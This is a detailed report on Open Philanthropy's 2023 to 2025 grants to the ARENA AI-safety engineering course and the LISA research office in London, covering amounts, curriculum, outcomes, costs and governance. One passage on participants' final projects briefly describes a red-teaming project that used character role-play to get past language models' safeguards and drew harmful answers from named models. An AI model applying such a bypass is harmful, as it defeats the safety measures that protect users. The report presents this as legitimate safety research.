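# Open Philanthropy's grants to ARENA and the London Initiative for Safe AI, 2023 to 2025

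## The funder, the two recipients and the grants

ARENA and LISA are London projects in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work in AI safety. LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI, runs a shared office for safety researchers and small organisations. Between February 2023 and March 2025, the American funder Open Philanthropy recommended ten grants to support them, worth $5,286,411 at the latest known amounts. Just under two-thirds of the money went to LISA, and two grants from early 2025 make up slightly more than half of the total.

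### The funder

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises wealthy donors on where to give and handles most of the work of giving. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, the couple fund most of its grants and cover its running costs.

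Their own foundation, Good Ventures, dates from 2012. It has no full-time staff and relies on the research of Open Philanthropy and of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2023 it funded $575 million of grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The grants to ARENA and LISA that year came to about an eighth of one percent of that sum. Although they matter a good deal to two small London projects, they are a very small part of the funder's budget, so it may not have published a detailed case for them.

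In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner described Open Philanthropy's grantmaking process as it stood around 2016, when she managed it. A staff member, the grant investigator, first established why the project deserved money, what the money would mostly pay for, who else might fund it and what could go wrong. If the case still looked promising, the investigator asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest" to the applicant. This early check was meant to keep applicants from spending weeks on a proposal that the funder was never going to accept. The investigator and the applicant then settled the details, and senior staff signed off.

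By 2017 Open Philanthropy had added a rule about how much senior staff needed to agree with a programme officer's grantmaking. They should be persuaded by the case for at least half of it, and should find it easy to imagine agreeing with at least 90 percent if they knew more. The officer could spend the remaining 10 percent with only basic checks. Open Philanthropy's grant pages do not show which part of the rule applied to a given grant.

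After sign-off, the recommendation goes to the body that holds the money, which makes the final decision. That body may be Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes grants). It can refuse in principle, but Good Ventures, at least, seems to have little separation from Open Philanthropy. Tuna chairs both the foundation's board and the board that governs Open Philanthropy's grantmaking staff, and Moskovitz sits on both. A grant's entry on the Good Ventures website doesn't establish who paid, because the site has also covered a donor-advised fund, according to Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership*.

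Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 as part of an effort to attract more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The organisation wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". That relationship continues, and the organisation still recommends grants for other entities to award. It reports in *Who We Are* that it has directed more than $7 billion since 2014.

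### The recipients

Callum McDougall founded ARENA, a full-time course of four to six weeks. It teaches the engineering skills needed for technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Its cohorts are numbered, so ARENA 4.0 is the fourth. ARENA depended on a host early on, and Conjecture, a London AI company, agreed to house the programme in 2023.

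LISA opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues presented it in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* as a research centre that would support individual researchers and small organisations. Its early residents included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the London extension of MATS, a mentored research programme that began in Berkeley. ARENA was also a resident, and McDougall sat on LISA's advisory board, so the two recipients were never fully separate. LISA's legal name is Safe AI London Ltd, and it joined the charity register on 14 January 2025, according to Open Charities' *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Open Philanthropy had recommended three of its four grants by then.

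### The grants

Some of the money was general support, which a recipient may spend on any part of its work, and the rest was for a stated use. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance set a higher standard for general support than for project grants, because a whole organisation is harder to assess than a single project. Open Philanthropy expected general support to go to organisations with a proven record and plans close to what had already worked for them.

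LISA's first grant does not fit that description well. Open Philanthropy recommended $237,000 of general support in November 2023, about two months after the office opened, so there cannot have been much of a record to assess. The grant broke no rule, because the request for proposals covers a different programme. It fits better with Toner's account that the funder was willing to back people who seemed especially competent and short of money, without insisting on a track record.

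Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2024) records later general support for LISA, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records the largest grant of the series, also for general support. LISA's one restricted grant paid for a coworking space for two years.

All six ARENA grants were for the course. Since the course is most of what ARENA does, this restriction probably made little difference to how it could spend the money. In May 2023 one grant went to Conjecture, as host, on ARENA's behalf, and another went to the non-profit AI Safety Support, as listed in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023). Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) and *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) both list ARENA itself as the recipient.

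| Award date | Recipient | Purpose | Latest amount | Revision | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ARENA | Course | $18,800 | | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | Conjecture | Hosting ARENA | $223,569 | | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2023 | AI Safety Support | ARENA course | $146,165 | | Good Ventures |
| November 2023 | ARENA | Course | £80,268 ($98,186) | First £100,000 ($127,350) | Open Philanthropy (first amount) |
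| November 2023 | LISA | General support | $237,000 | | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2024 | LISA | Coworking space, two years | £640,000 ($821,248) | | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2024 | ARENA | Course | £245,895 ($318,272) | Updated August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 | LISA | General support | £563,600 ($739,105) | | Good Ventures |
| January 2025 | ARENA | Course | £845,790 ($1,037,061) | First £817,200 (about $1,000,000) | Good Ventures; Open Philanthropy (first amount) |
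| March 2025 | LISA | General support | £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | | Good Ventures |

On these figures ARENA received $1,842,053, including the money that went through its hosts, and LISA received $3,444,358. Together they were awarded $723,720 in 2023, $1,878,625 in 2024 and $2,684,066 in the first three months of 2025. The coworking grant alone covered two years, so the money available to the projects from month to month grew more smoothly than these yearly award totals suggest.

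Two entries in the table rest on weaker evidence than the others. The March 2024 date for the coworking grant and the reduced figure for ARENA's November 2023 grant both come from an aggregator's copy of the funder's grants database. The coworking grant was public by May 2024, when an archive saved Open Philanthropy's page about it. If Open Philanthropy awarded it in late 2023, $821,248 would move from the 2024 sum to the 2023 sum, and the overall total would stay the same. If ARENA's grant was not reduced, the total would rise to $5,315,575. The date of the Conjecture grant is better supported, because Good Ventures mentions "May 2023 support" in its entry for a later grant to the company.

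### Why other totals circulate

The cut to the November 2023 grant reduced ARENA's total by $29,164, and the May 2025 increase raised it by about $37,000, for a net gain of about $8,000. Good Ventures gave no reason for the increase.

The exchange rate affects the total more. Six of the ten grants were in pounds, and the funder converted each at the rate of the time, between $1.22 and $1.31 to the pound. Converting the total sterling amount at a single rate could give an answer about $320,000 higher or lower, depending on which end of that range is used.

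The largest gaps come from missing whole grants. Open Philanthropy usually noted on a grant page which earlier grant the new one followed, so a reader can trace the funding backwards. For ARENA, the notes lead from January 2025 to July 2024, then to November 2023 and February 2023, but skip the two host grants of May 2023, worth $369,734. For LISA, they lead from March 2025 to July 2024 and then to November 2023, skipping the coworking grant. Adding up only the grants found this way gives $4,095,429, which is almost $1.2 million too low.

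Two other grants are also easy to include by mistake. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* describes a recommended grant of £1,256,600 to a different organisation, partly for an initiative called "Safe AI London". That name is nearly LISA's legal name, and the amount is within £12,000 of LISA's largest grant. Conjecture also received a separate $223,134 for a four-week security bootcamp, $435 less than its grant for hosting ARENA.

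### From AI risk to capacity building

Open Philanthropy filed the 2023 grants to both projects under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", a focus area that also covered technical safety research. By mid-2024 it had put both under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. A global catastrophic risk is one that could cause severe harm worldwide, such as an extreme pandemic or the loss of control over powerful AI.

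LISA moved to a different area first, and ARENA followed in July 2024. The May 2024 copy of the page lists the coworking grant under an area for growing and empowering the community that works on such risks. A later copy of the same page uses the capacity-building label, so part of the apparent change is a new name for an existing area.

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* defines capacity building as work that brings new people into the field, supports those already there or contributes to public discussion of the subject. Its examples include bootcamps and coworking spaces. The programme mostly excludes research, although the funder says the distinction can be unclear.

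ARENA and LISA fit this definition better than they fitted the old one, and there is little sign that either changed its work to suit the new label. But Open Philanthropy did begin to describe ARENA more ambitiously. In 2023 it described a programme to help interested people improve their machine-learning skills. From July 2024 it described one that equips talented people to contribute directly to alignment in technical jobs. By the later description, a participant who learns a lot but then takes an unrelated job would count as only a limited success.

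Since its name change, Coefficient Giving has split the area's work between a fund for AI and a second fund. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the second fund as supporting projects that cut across different risks.

### The funder's stated reasons

The grant pages contain almost no argument for the grants. Most are two or three sentences giving the amount, a description of the recipient and the focus area. Open Philanthropy described LISA most fully in *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), the page for a $1.65 million grant, but wrote only that LISA is a charity that supports London's safety community and provides infrastructure for safety projects. The page includes no budget, target or account of what the earlier grants had achieved.

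Toner noted in 2017 that the funder had chosen to stop writing in detail about every grant and would save longer accounts mainly for those larger, more controversial or more interesting to its readers. Coefficient Giving later wrote that its early level of transparency "didn't scale well". An internal write-up very likely exists for each ARENA and LISA grant, since the process calls for one.

The funder's staff have published a case for capacity building in general. The most developed version is *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, a member of the team responsible. It starts from a simple multiplier. A person who persuades an equally talented friend to make a career of safety work probably adds more than they would by spending the same time on the work themselves, because the friend contributes a whole career. The argument depends on how valuable the person's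 own work would have been, and on whether deliberate efforts can change what other people do with their lives.

In 2020 and again in 2023, the team surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In the 2023 survey, it asked respondents, without prompting, to name the four biggest influences on their careers, and 60 percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25 percent, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, by 20 percent.

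This is decent evidence that such programmes matter to people who end up in the field, but much weaker evidence that ARENA and LISA do. The closest equivalents to ARENA on the list are MLAB and REMIX, two bootcamps run by the Berkeley group Redwood Research, and only seven of 329 respondents named either. Neither ARENA nor LISA is among the commonly listed influences, though ARENA was new in 2023 and LISA had only just opened, or had not yet opened, when people answered. The survey was also unlikely to reach people who took a course and later left the field, and those who stayed can only guess what they would have done otherwise.

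Asya acknowledges that the post offers no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct work, and that such projects can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting important ideas or giving influence to people who make the field worse. Asya judges that the benefits have substantially outweighed the damage.

In an interview in the same post, Asya names LISA among the team's biggest grantees. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and LISA's known grant from that year, made in March, is about one percent of that. Either Asya used "biggest" loosely, or LISA has received more money that does not appear in the public listings. The March grant is the latest known award to either project, but this is poor evidence that the funding stopped, because Coefficient Giving replaced its central grants database in November 2025 with a selection of featured grants for each fund.

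## What the ARENA grants paid for

ARENA had run its course eight times by the summer of 2026, and it scheduled a ninth run for October and November.

### From application to last day

The eighth cohort, ARENA 8.0, is the latest with published results. ARENA took applications from 24 February to 8 March 2026, followed by a coding test in late March and early April and then an online interview. It was looking for technical skill, especially in Python programming, and for people likely to go into AI safety rather than general AI development. It needs the second criterion because the course teaches skills useful for both.

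ARENA received 571 applications. In its report on the cohort, it says it accepted 30 people in one place and 35 in another. The higher number fits better with the rest of its account, in which eight people could not come and 27 started. One left partway through, so 26 finished. ARENA had advertised mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety channels and to its own mailing list, so most applicants were probably already interested in the subject. Eight of the 26 who finished came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

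Most days begin with a lecture. Participants then work through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand. They fill in a two-minute form at the end of the day, and an algorithm uses their answers to choose future pairs.

The first week is optional and covers neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights. Participants build and train small networks. Only two people skipped that week in ARENA 8.0.

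The second week covers transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, and interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output. Participants build a transformer and then repeat published experiments on what happens inside one. It was the most popular week of ARENA 8.0, but several people found the pace too fast, and some got through only about half the material.

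The third week covers reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, rewarding actions that turn out well. Participants start with simple simulated environments and work up to the method developers use to train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

The fourth week covers evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Participants write a multiple-choice test, then build and test an agent, a model that can act using software tools. They use Inspect, a software library from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). ARENA added the week for its fourth cohort because it knew of no good teaching materials on the subject.

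In the last week, each participant does a small research project, often trying to reproduce or extend a published paper. Since the fifth cohort, that week has also included careers talks and conversations with former participants.

For the ninth cohort, ARENA offered to pay for all travel to and from London, any visa, accommodation and meals. It pays no stipend, so someone who takes unpaid leave gives up as much as five weeks' salary. The offer was smaller for the third cohort, when ARENA provided meals, £500 for travel, £1,000 for housing and up to £500 for a visa.

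The other large expense is presumably staff. McDougall, the founder, was a teaching assistant throughout the third cohort. A new team led by Chloe Li ran the fourth, with rotating teaching assistants. Since the fifth, James Hindmarch has led the programme, Joly Scriven has run operations and David Quarel has been head teaching assistant. McDougall still teaches some sessions, and in 2026 he wrote a new chapter of the curriculum. ARENA's cohort reports include no budget, so it is unclear how much of the money went to staff, housing and new teaching material.

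### Which grant paid for which cohort

The funder did not say which cohort each grant was for, so most of the matches below rest on dates.

| Cohort | Dates | Applications | Participants | Likely funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Before May 2023 | | | February 2023 grant |
| 2.0 | 22 May to 30 June 2023 | | At least 16 | Two grants of May 2023 |
| 3.0 | 8 January to 2 February 2024 (planned) | | 11 | November 2023 grant |
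| 4.0 | 2 September to 4 October 2024 | About 350 | 33 | July 2024 grant |
| 5.0 | 28 April to 30 May 2025 | About 350 | 28 | January 2025 grant |
| 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October 2025 | About 280 | 27 | January 2025 grant |
| 7.0 | 5 January to 6 February 2026 | About 370 | 29 | January 2025 grant |
| 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | 571 | 26 | Coefficient Giving, grant not identified |

The match for ARENA 2.0 is fairly secure because the funder described the two host grants as a pair and the course began that same month. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture* reproduces the funder's description. ARENA held the course in a WeWork office in Moorgate, which it shared with MATS. At least 16 people took part, based on the number who answered questions in the exit survey.

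ARENA opened applications for 4.0 on 6 July 2024, the same month as the grant, and had about a month to choose the cohort. The team thought it had probably missed some strong candidates because of the short notice. Waiting for the grant would explain the rush, although ARENA did not give that as the reason.

The link between the 2025 grant and the next three cohorts is stronger, because ARENA described 7.0 as part of its "2025 grant period" even though it ran in early 2026.

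ARENA thanked Coefficient Giving for its "generous support", so the funder almost certainly paid for at least part of 8.0. If the 2025 grant period ended with 7.0, the money probably came from a newer grant that does not appear in the public listings, though it could also have been left over from 2025.

### What participants learned

ARENA measures its results by surveying participants at the start and end of the course. Since ARENA 5.0, it has asked them both times to rate their skill in each subject out of ten. It also asks how long they would have needed to learn the material alone, using ARENA's free exercises. The table gives the average answers.

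| Cohort | Interpretability, before and after | Reinforcement learning, before and after | Evaluations, before and after | Estimated time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | | | | 10.2 weeks |
| 5.0 | 3.4, 6.1 | 3.2, 6.4 | 3.9, 7.5 | 9.3 weeks |
| 6.0 | 3.7, 6.1 | 3.2, 5.8 | 4.2, 7.0 | 10.8 weeks |
| 7.0 | 3.7, 7.0 | 4.0, 7.0 | 4.5, 7.9 | 9.4 weeks |
| 8.0 | 3.7, 6.4 | 3.0, 6.0 | 3.7, 7.3 | 9.6 weeks |

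Self-rated gains are between 2.4 and 3.6 points in every subject and cohort. Participants spent a month on these exercises and almost certainly learned a good deal, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because nobody tested them at the end. ARENA gives applicants a coding test, and a similar test on the last day would be much better evidence than a self-rating.

Some participants in 6.0 thought the ratings understated their progress. ARENA explained that they had not known at the start how much there was to learn, and so had rated themselves too highly. ARENA then asked the next two cohorts how accurate their first ratings had been. In 7.0 roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In 8.0 most said about right, and more said too low than too high. So there is little sign that the real gains were larger than the surveys show.

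The estimates of self-study time cover the material taught in four weeks, including the optional first week. Subtracting those four weeks leaves a saving of about five to seven weeks per person. Almost none of the saving comes from the evaluations week, whose material participants in ARENA 8.0 thought they could have learned alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning.

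One participant in ARENA 8.0, however, wrote that the main value of the course was not speed but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If many participants would never have finished the material alone, counting the weeks saved may be the wrong way to measure the benefit.

The final projects are a more direct sign of ability. O'Rourke and McDougall, who wrote the report on ARENA 2.0, described one that automated a way to bypass language models' safeguards by getting them to play a character, and it drew harmful answers from models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This is real research, although the project had two outside mentors and was one of a few the organisers picked out as especially impressive. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted future projects scored for originality, depth of understanding and code quality, but ARENA's later reports still rely mostly on surveys.

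### Jobs

Jobs are the most important result given the funder's stated purpose, and ARENA counts them on the last day of the course. Four of the 33 participants in 4.0 had a full-time AI safety position by then, as did eight of 28 in 5.0, four of 27 in 6.0 and six of 26 in 8.0. ARENA reported none for 7.0. The total was 22 positions among 143 participants.

At least half of these job offers did not come from the course. All six people in ARENA 8.0 had their offers before it started. ARENA wrote that most of the eight in 5.0 also had offers beforehand, and had come largely because the material would help them do those jobs better. Many of the eight were going into research posts or doctorates. This is a reasonable use of a training course, but it means ARENA was improving the skills of people the field had already recruited.

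ARENA didn't say when participants in 4.0 and 6.0 received their job offers. A reader of the 4.0 report asked how four people had got through hiring processes in about four weeks, and whether they would have found the jobs anyway. At least some of them had probably applied before the programme began.

ARENA credits the course with starting hiring processes for at least two people in 6.0, one in 7.0 and two in 8.0, and with helping another person in 6.0 find a part-time role. It called the two cases in 8.0 "counterfactual placements", meaning jobs that would not have happened without the course, although neither person had been hired yet.

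But the last day of a training course is too early to judge it, so these small numbers should not count heavily against it. In every cohort since 4.0, at least half the participants were applying for safety jobs or planning to. O'Rourke and McDougall expected the job results of 2.0 to take a year or two to appear, because many participants were still undergraduates. They planned to contact everyone after about six months to ask whether the course had helped them get their current position.

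ARENA's reports on 4.0 to 8.0 include no results from such a follow-up. Its call for applicants to 9.0 listed research programmes and safety organisations that alumni had joined, but not how many had joined them or how many had left the field.

Even a full list of alumni jobs wouldn't show what those people would have done without ARENA. Liza Tennant, for example, joined Google DeepMind after taking part in ARENA 5.0. She gave her own cohort a guest lecture on reinforcement learning, so she clearly didn't need ARENA to teach her that subject, though it may have helped her in other ways.

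ARENA could better measure its effect on careers by comparing participants with people who won a place but could not attend. There were 22 such people across ARENA 5.0, 7.0 and 8.0. Some may have joined a later cohort, but the rest passed the same selection and missed the course, often for reasons such as visas or personal circumstances. If their careers have been similar to participants' careers, ARENA probably made little difference to who entered the field. The group is small, but even a rough comparison would be more informative than another survey on the last day of the course.

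### Cost per place

ARENA does not publish its costs, but the grants allow two rough estimates of the cost per place. Good Ventures lists the July 2024 grant as £245,895. If all of it went to ARENA 4.0 and ARENA had no other income for that cohort, each of the 33 places cost about £7,450. If the £845,790 that Good Ventures lists for January 2025 paid for exactly 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, each of the 84 places cost about £10,070.

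The second estimate depends heavily on when the grant period ended. If the 2025 money also covered all of 8.0, the cost falls to about £7,690 for each of 110 places, close to the figure for 4.0. Otherwise, the cost per place rose by about a third. Better housing would explain part of that rise. Several participants in 4.0 had complained of maintenance problems and long journeys, and ARENA raised its accommodation budget for 5.0. By 7.0 it housed everyone in one building near the office, at slightly higher cost. The cohorts were also a little smaller, which spread fixed costs over fewer people.

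Both figures are well below the early course's cost per place. If the two May 2023 grants went entirely to ARENA 2.0 and it had 16 participants, each place cost about $23,000, compared with about $9,600 for 4.0. The 2023 course lasted six weeks, and O'Rourke and McDougall called it "quite expensive to run". They thought they could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget, partly by moving into LISA's office.

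These estimates omit the pay that participants give up, and may omit part of the cost of the office, since LISA has grants of its own. They also include costs outside the London course, because ARENA's staff write exercises that anyone can use for free. More than 300 people had joined an online group for studying these exercises by 2023, so some of the grant money paid for the education of people who never came to London.

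### The dispute over cost

One reader of the 4.0 report objected that readers could not tell whether ARENA was cost-effective, because the organisers had not said how much they had spent. Two participants had become less sure that AI safety was right for them, and ARENA counted this as a benefit because they had tested their fit in "a comparatively low-cost way". The reader did not think five weeks with all expenses paid was cheap, and suggested a hackathon (a short research contest) instead.

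ARENA replied that it was confident the course was among the most cost-effective of its kind. It argued that an extra participant cost relatively little because ARENA covered travel and accommodation but paid no stipend. It also cited the four participants who had jobs and the 24 who were looking for one or planning to, and said a hackathon might be a useful introduction to the field but could not replace four weeks of training.

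The team is right about hackathons, at least for people who already know they want to work in AI safety. But it did not answer the main question. It gave no figure for the cost of an extra participant, and even a low figure would not account for the teaching staff and the curriculum. Another reader brought up the £245,895 grant. The team also described two doubters out of 33 as low attrition, which weakens its original claim, because testing people's fit can't be a large part of the course's value if the course puts hardly anyone off.

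A closer rival is TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, which taught ARENA's material part-time in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants kept their jobs or continued their degrees, and met in person every Saturday for 14 weeks. They worked in pairs and had a remote teaching assistant. TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Each of the 19 had paid a A$150 deposit and received A$165 back for completing the course.

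The programme cost A$18,880, or A$899 (about £430) per participant, which is less than a sixteenth of the lower estimate for ARENA. The organisers estimated that each additional student would cost A$382 until they needed a second teaching assistant.

TARA's results seem respectable compared with ARENA's. Three participants found part-time AI safety work directly because of their projects, and another accepted a place on a research programme. Fifteen of the 19 finishers said they were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, and one said they were less motivated. On average, the finishers estimated a 42 percent chance that they would have completed the curriculum alone, which supports the view that much of the value of such courses comes from getting people to finish.

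TARA was cheaper than ARENA, but the difference in price exaggerates the difference in efficiency. Volunteers ran TARA, the venues were free, and nobody needed flights or accommodation. The organisers expected later runs to cost more. TARA also taught less, covering about one day of ARENA's material each week and leaving out reinforcement learning, so its participants saw roughly half of what ARENA teaches before they began their projects. It also could not offer daily contact with working safety researchers, and its organisers thought they had done too little to help participants with their next steps.

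TARA's organisers wanted to reach people at an earlier stage, some of whom might go on to full-time research programmes. They did not present TARA as a replacement for residential courses. TARA was cheap partly because it used a curriculum that ARENA had already written.

After 5.0, ARENA concluded that it would do more good by supporting outside courses and people studying alone than by making small improvements to the London programme. It has since built a new website for the material and said it hoped to hire someone to work on the curriculum full-time. After 8.0, it wrote that it also wanted to expand its in-person programmes in the near future.

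## What the LISA grants paid for

ARENA teaches its course in LISA's office near Old Street. When LISA advertised for its first chief executive in early 2025, it called the office its "primary project" and had five full-time staff. LISA therefore probably spent most of the grant money on rent, meals and wages, although it had planned to do much more.

### What members get

According to the founding announcement by Fox and colleagues, the original package gave residents 24-hour use of a desk and monitor, in a private room or on the open floor. It also included lunch, dinner and snacks, meeting rooms and phone booths, and help with visas, housing and administration. LISA offers programmes that run in the office a similar package of full workstations, credits for booking meeting rooms, and a weekly breakfast club.

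Members can also go to talks. Early speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. LISA's calendar shows more than 120 sign-ups for a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill.

LISA hosted a limited number of short-term visitors for free and charged long-term residents rates that varied with their circumstances. It invited people who could not pay to get in touch anyway. Fox and colleagues did not give the rates, so it is hard to tell how much the grants subsidised a typical desk.

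ARENA's participants rated the office 8.9 out of ten in 2024, and the two cohorts in the first half of 2026 rated it 9.9 and 9.4, though there were complaints of crowding that year. But participants stayed for about five weeks and did not pay for their desks, so the price long-term tenants were willing to pay would be a better measure of what the office is worth.

### Who may join

LISA's research director, its operations director and an advisory board decided on applications. They considered whether an applicant shared LISA's mission, could do good research and would fit in with the people already there. Most residents needed a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, and LISA could ask their former mentors, supervisors or employers for advice.

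One reader of the announcement understood that LISA wanted about 70 percent of members to be technical researchers, and suggested making more room for people who work on policy. Fox and colleagues replied that there was no rigid split. They expected many applications from researchers visiting from abroad, and from people in Britain who wanted a desk only once or twice a week.

An early version of LISA's rules offered affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation memberships. The later *Membership overview* lists only visiting and organisation memberships. Visiting members can reserve a desk, but the category is partly for people who mainly work elsewhere. Fixed desks and private offices are for organisations. LISA still had many individual researchers in early 2025, with ties to more than 50 outside organisations and universities. Even so, the newer rules seem less suited to independent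 researchers with no other workplace, who were among the people LISA had most wanted to help.

### Why trained people might need an office

LISA's founders thought AI safety was losing people after they had trained. Someone might finish MATS or a relevant doctorate, want to continue in safety research, and find that few organisations were hiring. They could work independently, but Fox and colleagues thought people got less done alone because nobody challenged their ideas or kept them motivated. They could also start an organisation, but finding co-founders and setting up a legal body that could receive grants took time away from research.

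Safety researchers sometimes need to discuss sensitive work in private. They also benefit from having someone nearby who can fix a software problem or spend ten minutes looking for flaws in a new idea. An ordinary shared office would not help much with these needs. According to Fox and colleagues, no office in London other than LISA's admitted only AI safety professionals.

This is plausible, but Fox and colleagues did not compare researchers who had such an office with similar people who didn't. If the main problem is a shortage of jobs, an office can solve it only by helping new organisations start and hire people. Another reader objected that the plan had many stages and no dates, and that its last stages relied on a single route to success while AI was advancing quickly.

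Fox and colleagues considered whether the best researchers would take jobs in industry. They said LISA would count a resident's move to an industry safety job as a success, and would still be useful to people whose research no company supported. This is reasonable, but it makes LISA's record harder to judge, because residents can count in its favour whether they stay or leave.

### Fiscal sponsorship and fellowships

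The founding announcement included two plans that would have helped with legal structures and pay. One was fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and manages grants for a project that is not a legal entity. LISA listed this as "upcoming", along with a service that would make it the formal employer of some researchers. The other was to offer annual fellowships to people who had already done strong safety research. Fellows would meet the research director every two weeks and report on their progress every three months.

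There is little sign that LISA carried out either plan. Its advert for a chief executive described the office's tenants and programmes in some detail but mentioned neither plan. A job advert is weak evidence on its own, but the size of the grants also suggests that the fellowships did not go ahead as planned.

In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, LISA set out three possible budgets for a year:

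| Budget | What it would cover | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Staff and a minimal office with room for 120 researchers | $1.22 million |
| Core | The above, plus subsidised space for individuals and new organisations | $2.28 million |
| Core and fellowships | The above, plus ten research fellows at about $100,000 each | $3.74 million |

Open Philanthropy's grants were closer to the first two budgets. If LISA spent half of the two-year coworking grant each year, and the July 2024 general support lasted one year, it had about $1.12 million from the funder for that year at the appeal's exchange rate, slightly less than the basic budget. If the March 2025 grant also lasted a year, LISA had about $2.02 million for the next year, still less than the core budget. Fees and other donors may have added to these sums, but the known grants could not have paid for both the core office and ten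 fellows.

So the grants probably did more to give researchers colleagues and a place to work than to give them salaries or a legal home.

### From a MATS project to a charity

LISA grew out of MATS. Its founders included Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, the co-directors of MATS, and Mike Brozowski, who had managed the programme's business operations in London. According to the charity register, the company was formed on 19 June 2023 and changed its name on 24 October, so the office opened in September under an earlier name.

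LISA's earlier name was probably MATS London Ltd. LISA wrote that Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, another grant programme, had funded its first six months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a Lightspeed grant of $282,300 to MATS London Ltd, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. If this was LISA, Open Philanthropy provided about 46 percent of the known start-up money and Tallinn provided the rest.

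The first office was in a Techspace building on Commercial Road, in east London. Fox and colleagues wrote in the announcement that LISA would probably move to the Old Street area within months. It had moved there by 31 July 2024, when *Women in AI Safety London meetup* (2024) gave its address as 25 Holywell Row. The company had changed its registered address on 27 March, but to a building in Old Bond Street, so that date does not show when the researchers moved.

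The coworking grant probably paid for part of the new office. LISA's appeal on Manifund also gives some support to the recorded award date of March 2024. In it, LISA wrote that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for its first six months and that it was seeking more money from the same funder, which would be odd if it already had a two-year grant.

On 25 July 2024 Brozowski, Smith and James Fox resigned as directors of the company. The company adopted new articles the same day, apparently as part of preparing to become a charity. English law restricts the payment of charity trustees, and Brozowski and Fox were paid staff. The resignations almost certainly did not result from a falling-out, since both were still running LISA in early 2025, as operations director and research director. The rule does not explain Smith's resignation, because Smith's role had been unpaid.

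By February 2025, a month after it became a charity, LISA was looking for a chief executive at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000. The chief executive would have to find more donors and develop other sources of income, so LISA probably thought it relied on too few funders.

The table matches each grant to what LISA was doing at the time.

| Grant | What LISA was doing | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
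| November 2023, general support | Running its first office | LISA named Open Philanthropy as a funder of its first six months |
| March 2024, coworking space | Planning or making the move to Holywell Row | The grant's stated purpose fits, but the link to the move rests on dates |
| July 2024, general support | Changing its board and articles | Dates only |
| March 2025, general support | Looking for a chief executive | Dates only |

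The last two matches show only what was happening when the money arrived, not that Open Philanthropy paid for those changes in particular. Much of the money probably went on ordinary running costs.

### The accounts

LISA's first accounts cover June 2023 to 30 June 2024. According to the company-data service Endole, they show five employees, total assets of about £517,000 and liabilities of about £214,000, leaving net assets of about £303,000.

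LISA had only about £26,000 of this in the bank, enough for about ten days at the rate of spending in its basic budget. The other assets may have included grant payments it hadn't yet received, furniture or a deposit on the office, but Endole's summary doesn't separate them. LISA was probably not close to failing, since it already had the two-year coworking grant, but it had very little cash when Open Philanthropy recommended another £563,600 the following month.

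Endole lists LISA's turnover as unreported, so these figures do not show how much of its income came from grants and how much from fees. The next accounts, for the year to June 2025, were due by 31 March 2026 and should be more useful, because charity accounts normally separate donations from income earned by providing services. Open Charities' entry for LISA has no income figures, even though it is recent enough to include a trustee who joined in spring 2026. Open Philanthropy's share of LISA's income is therefore unknown.

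Other donors are also hard to trace. LISA had hoped for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the fund lists no grant under LISA's usual name in 2025 or 2026.

### Ties between LISA and its tenants

LISA's advisory board, which helped decide who could join, consisted of leaders of organisations already in the office. Besides McDougall, it included Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research. This gave LISA free expertise and a way to hear what its tenants wanted. But the tenants had reasons to favour people they knew, or to protect their own space when the office was full. Fox and colleagues did not explain how the board would handle an application in which one of its members had an interest.

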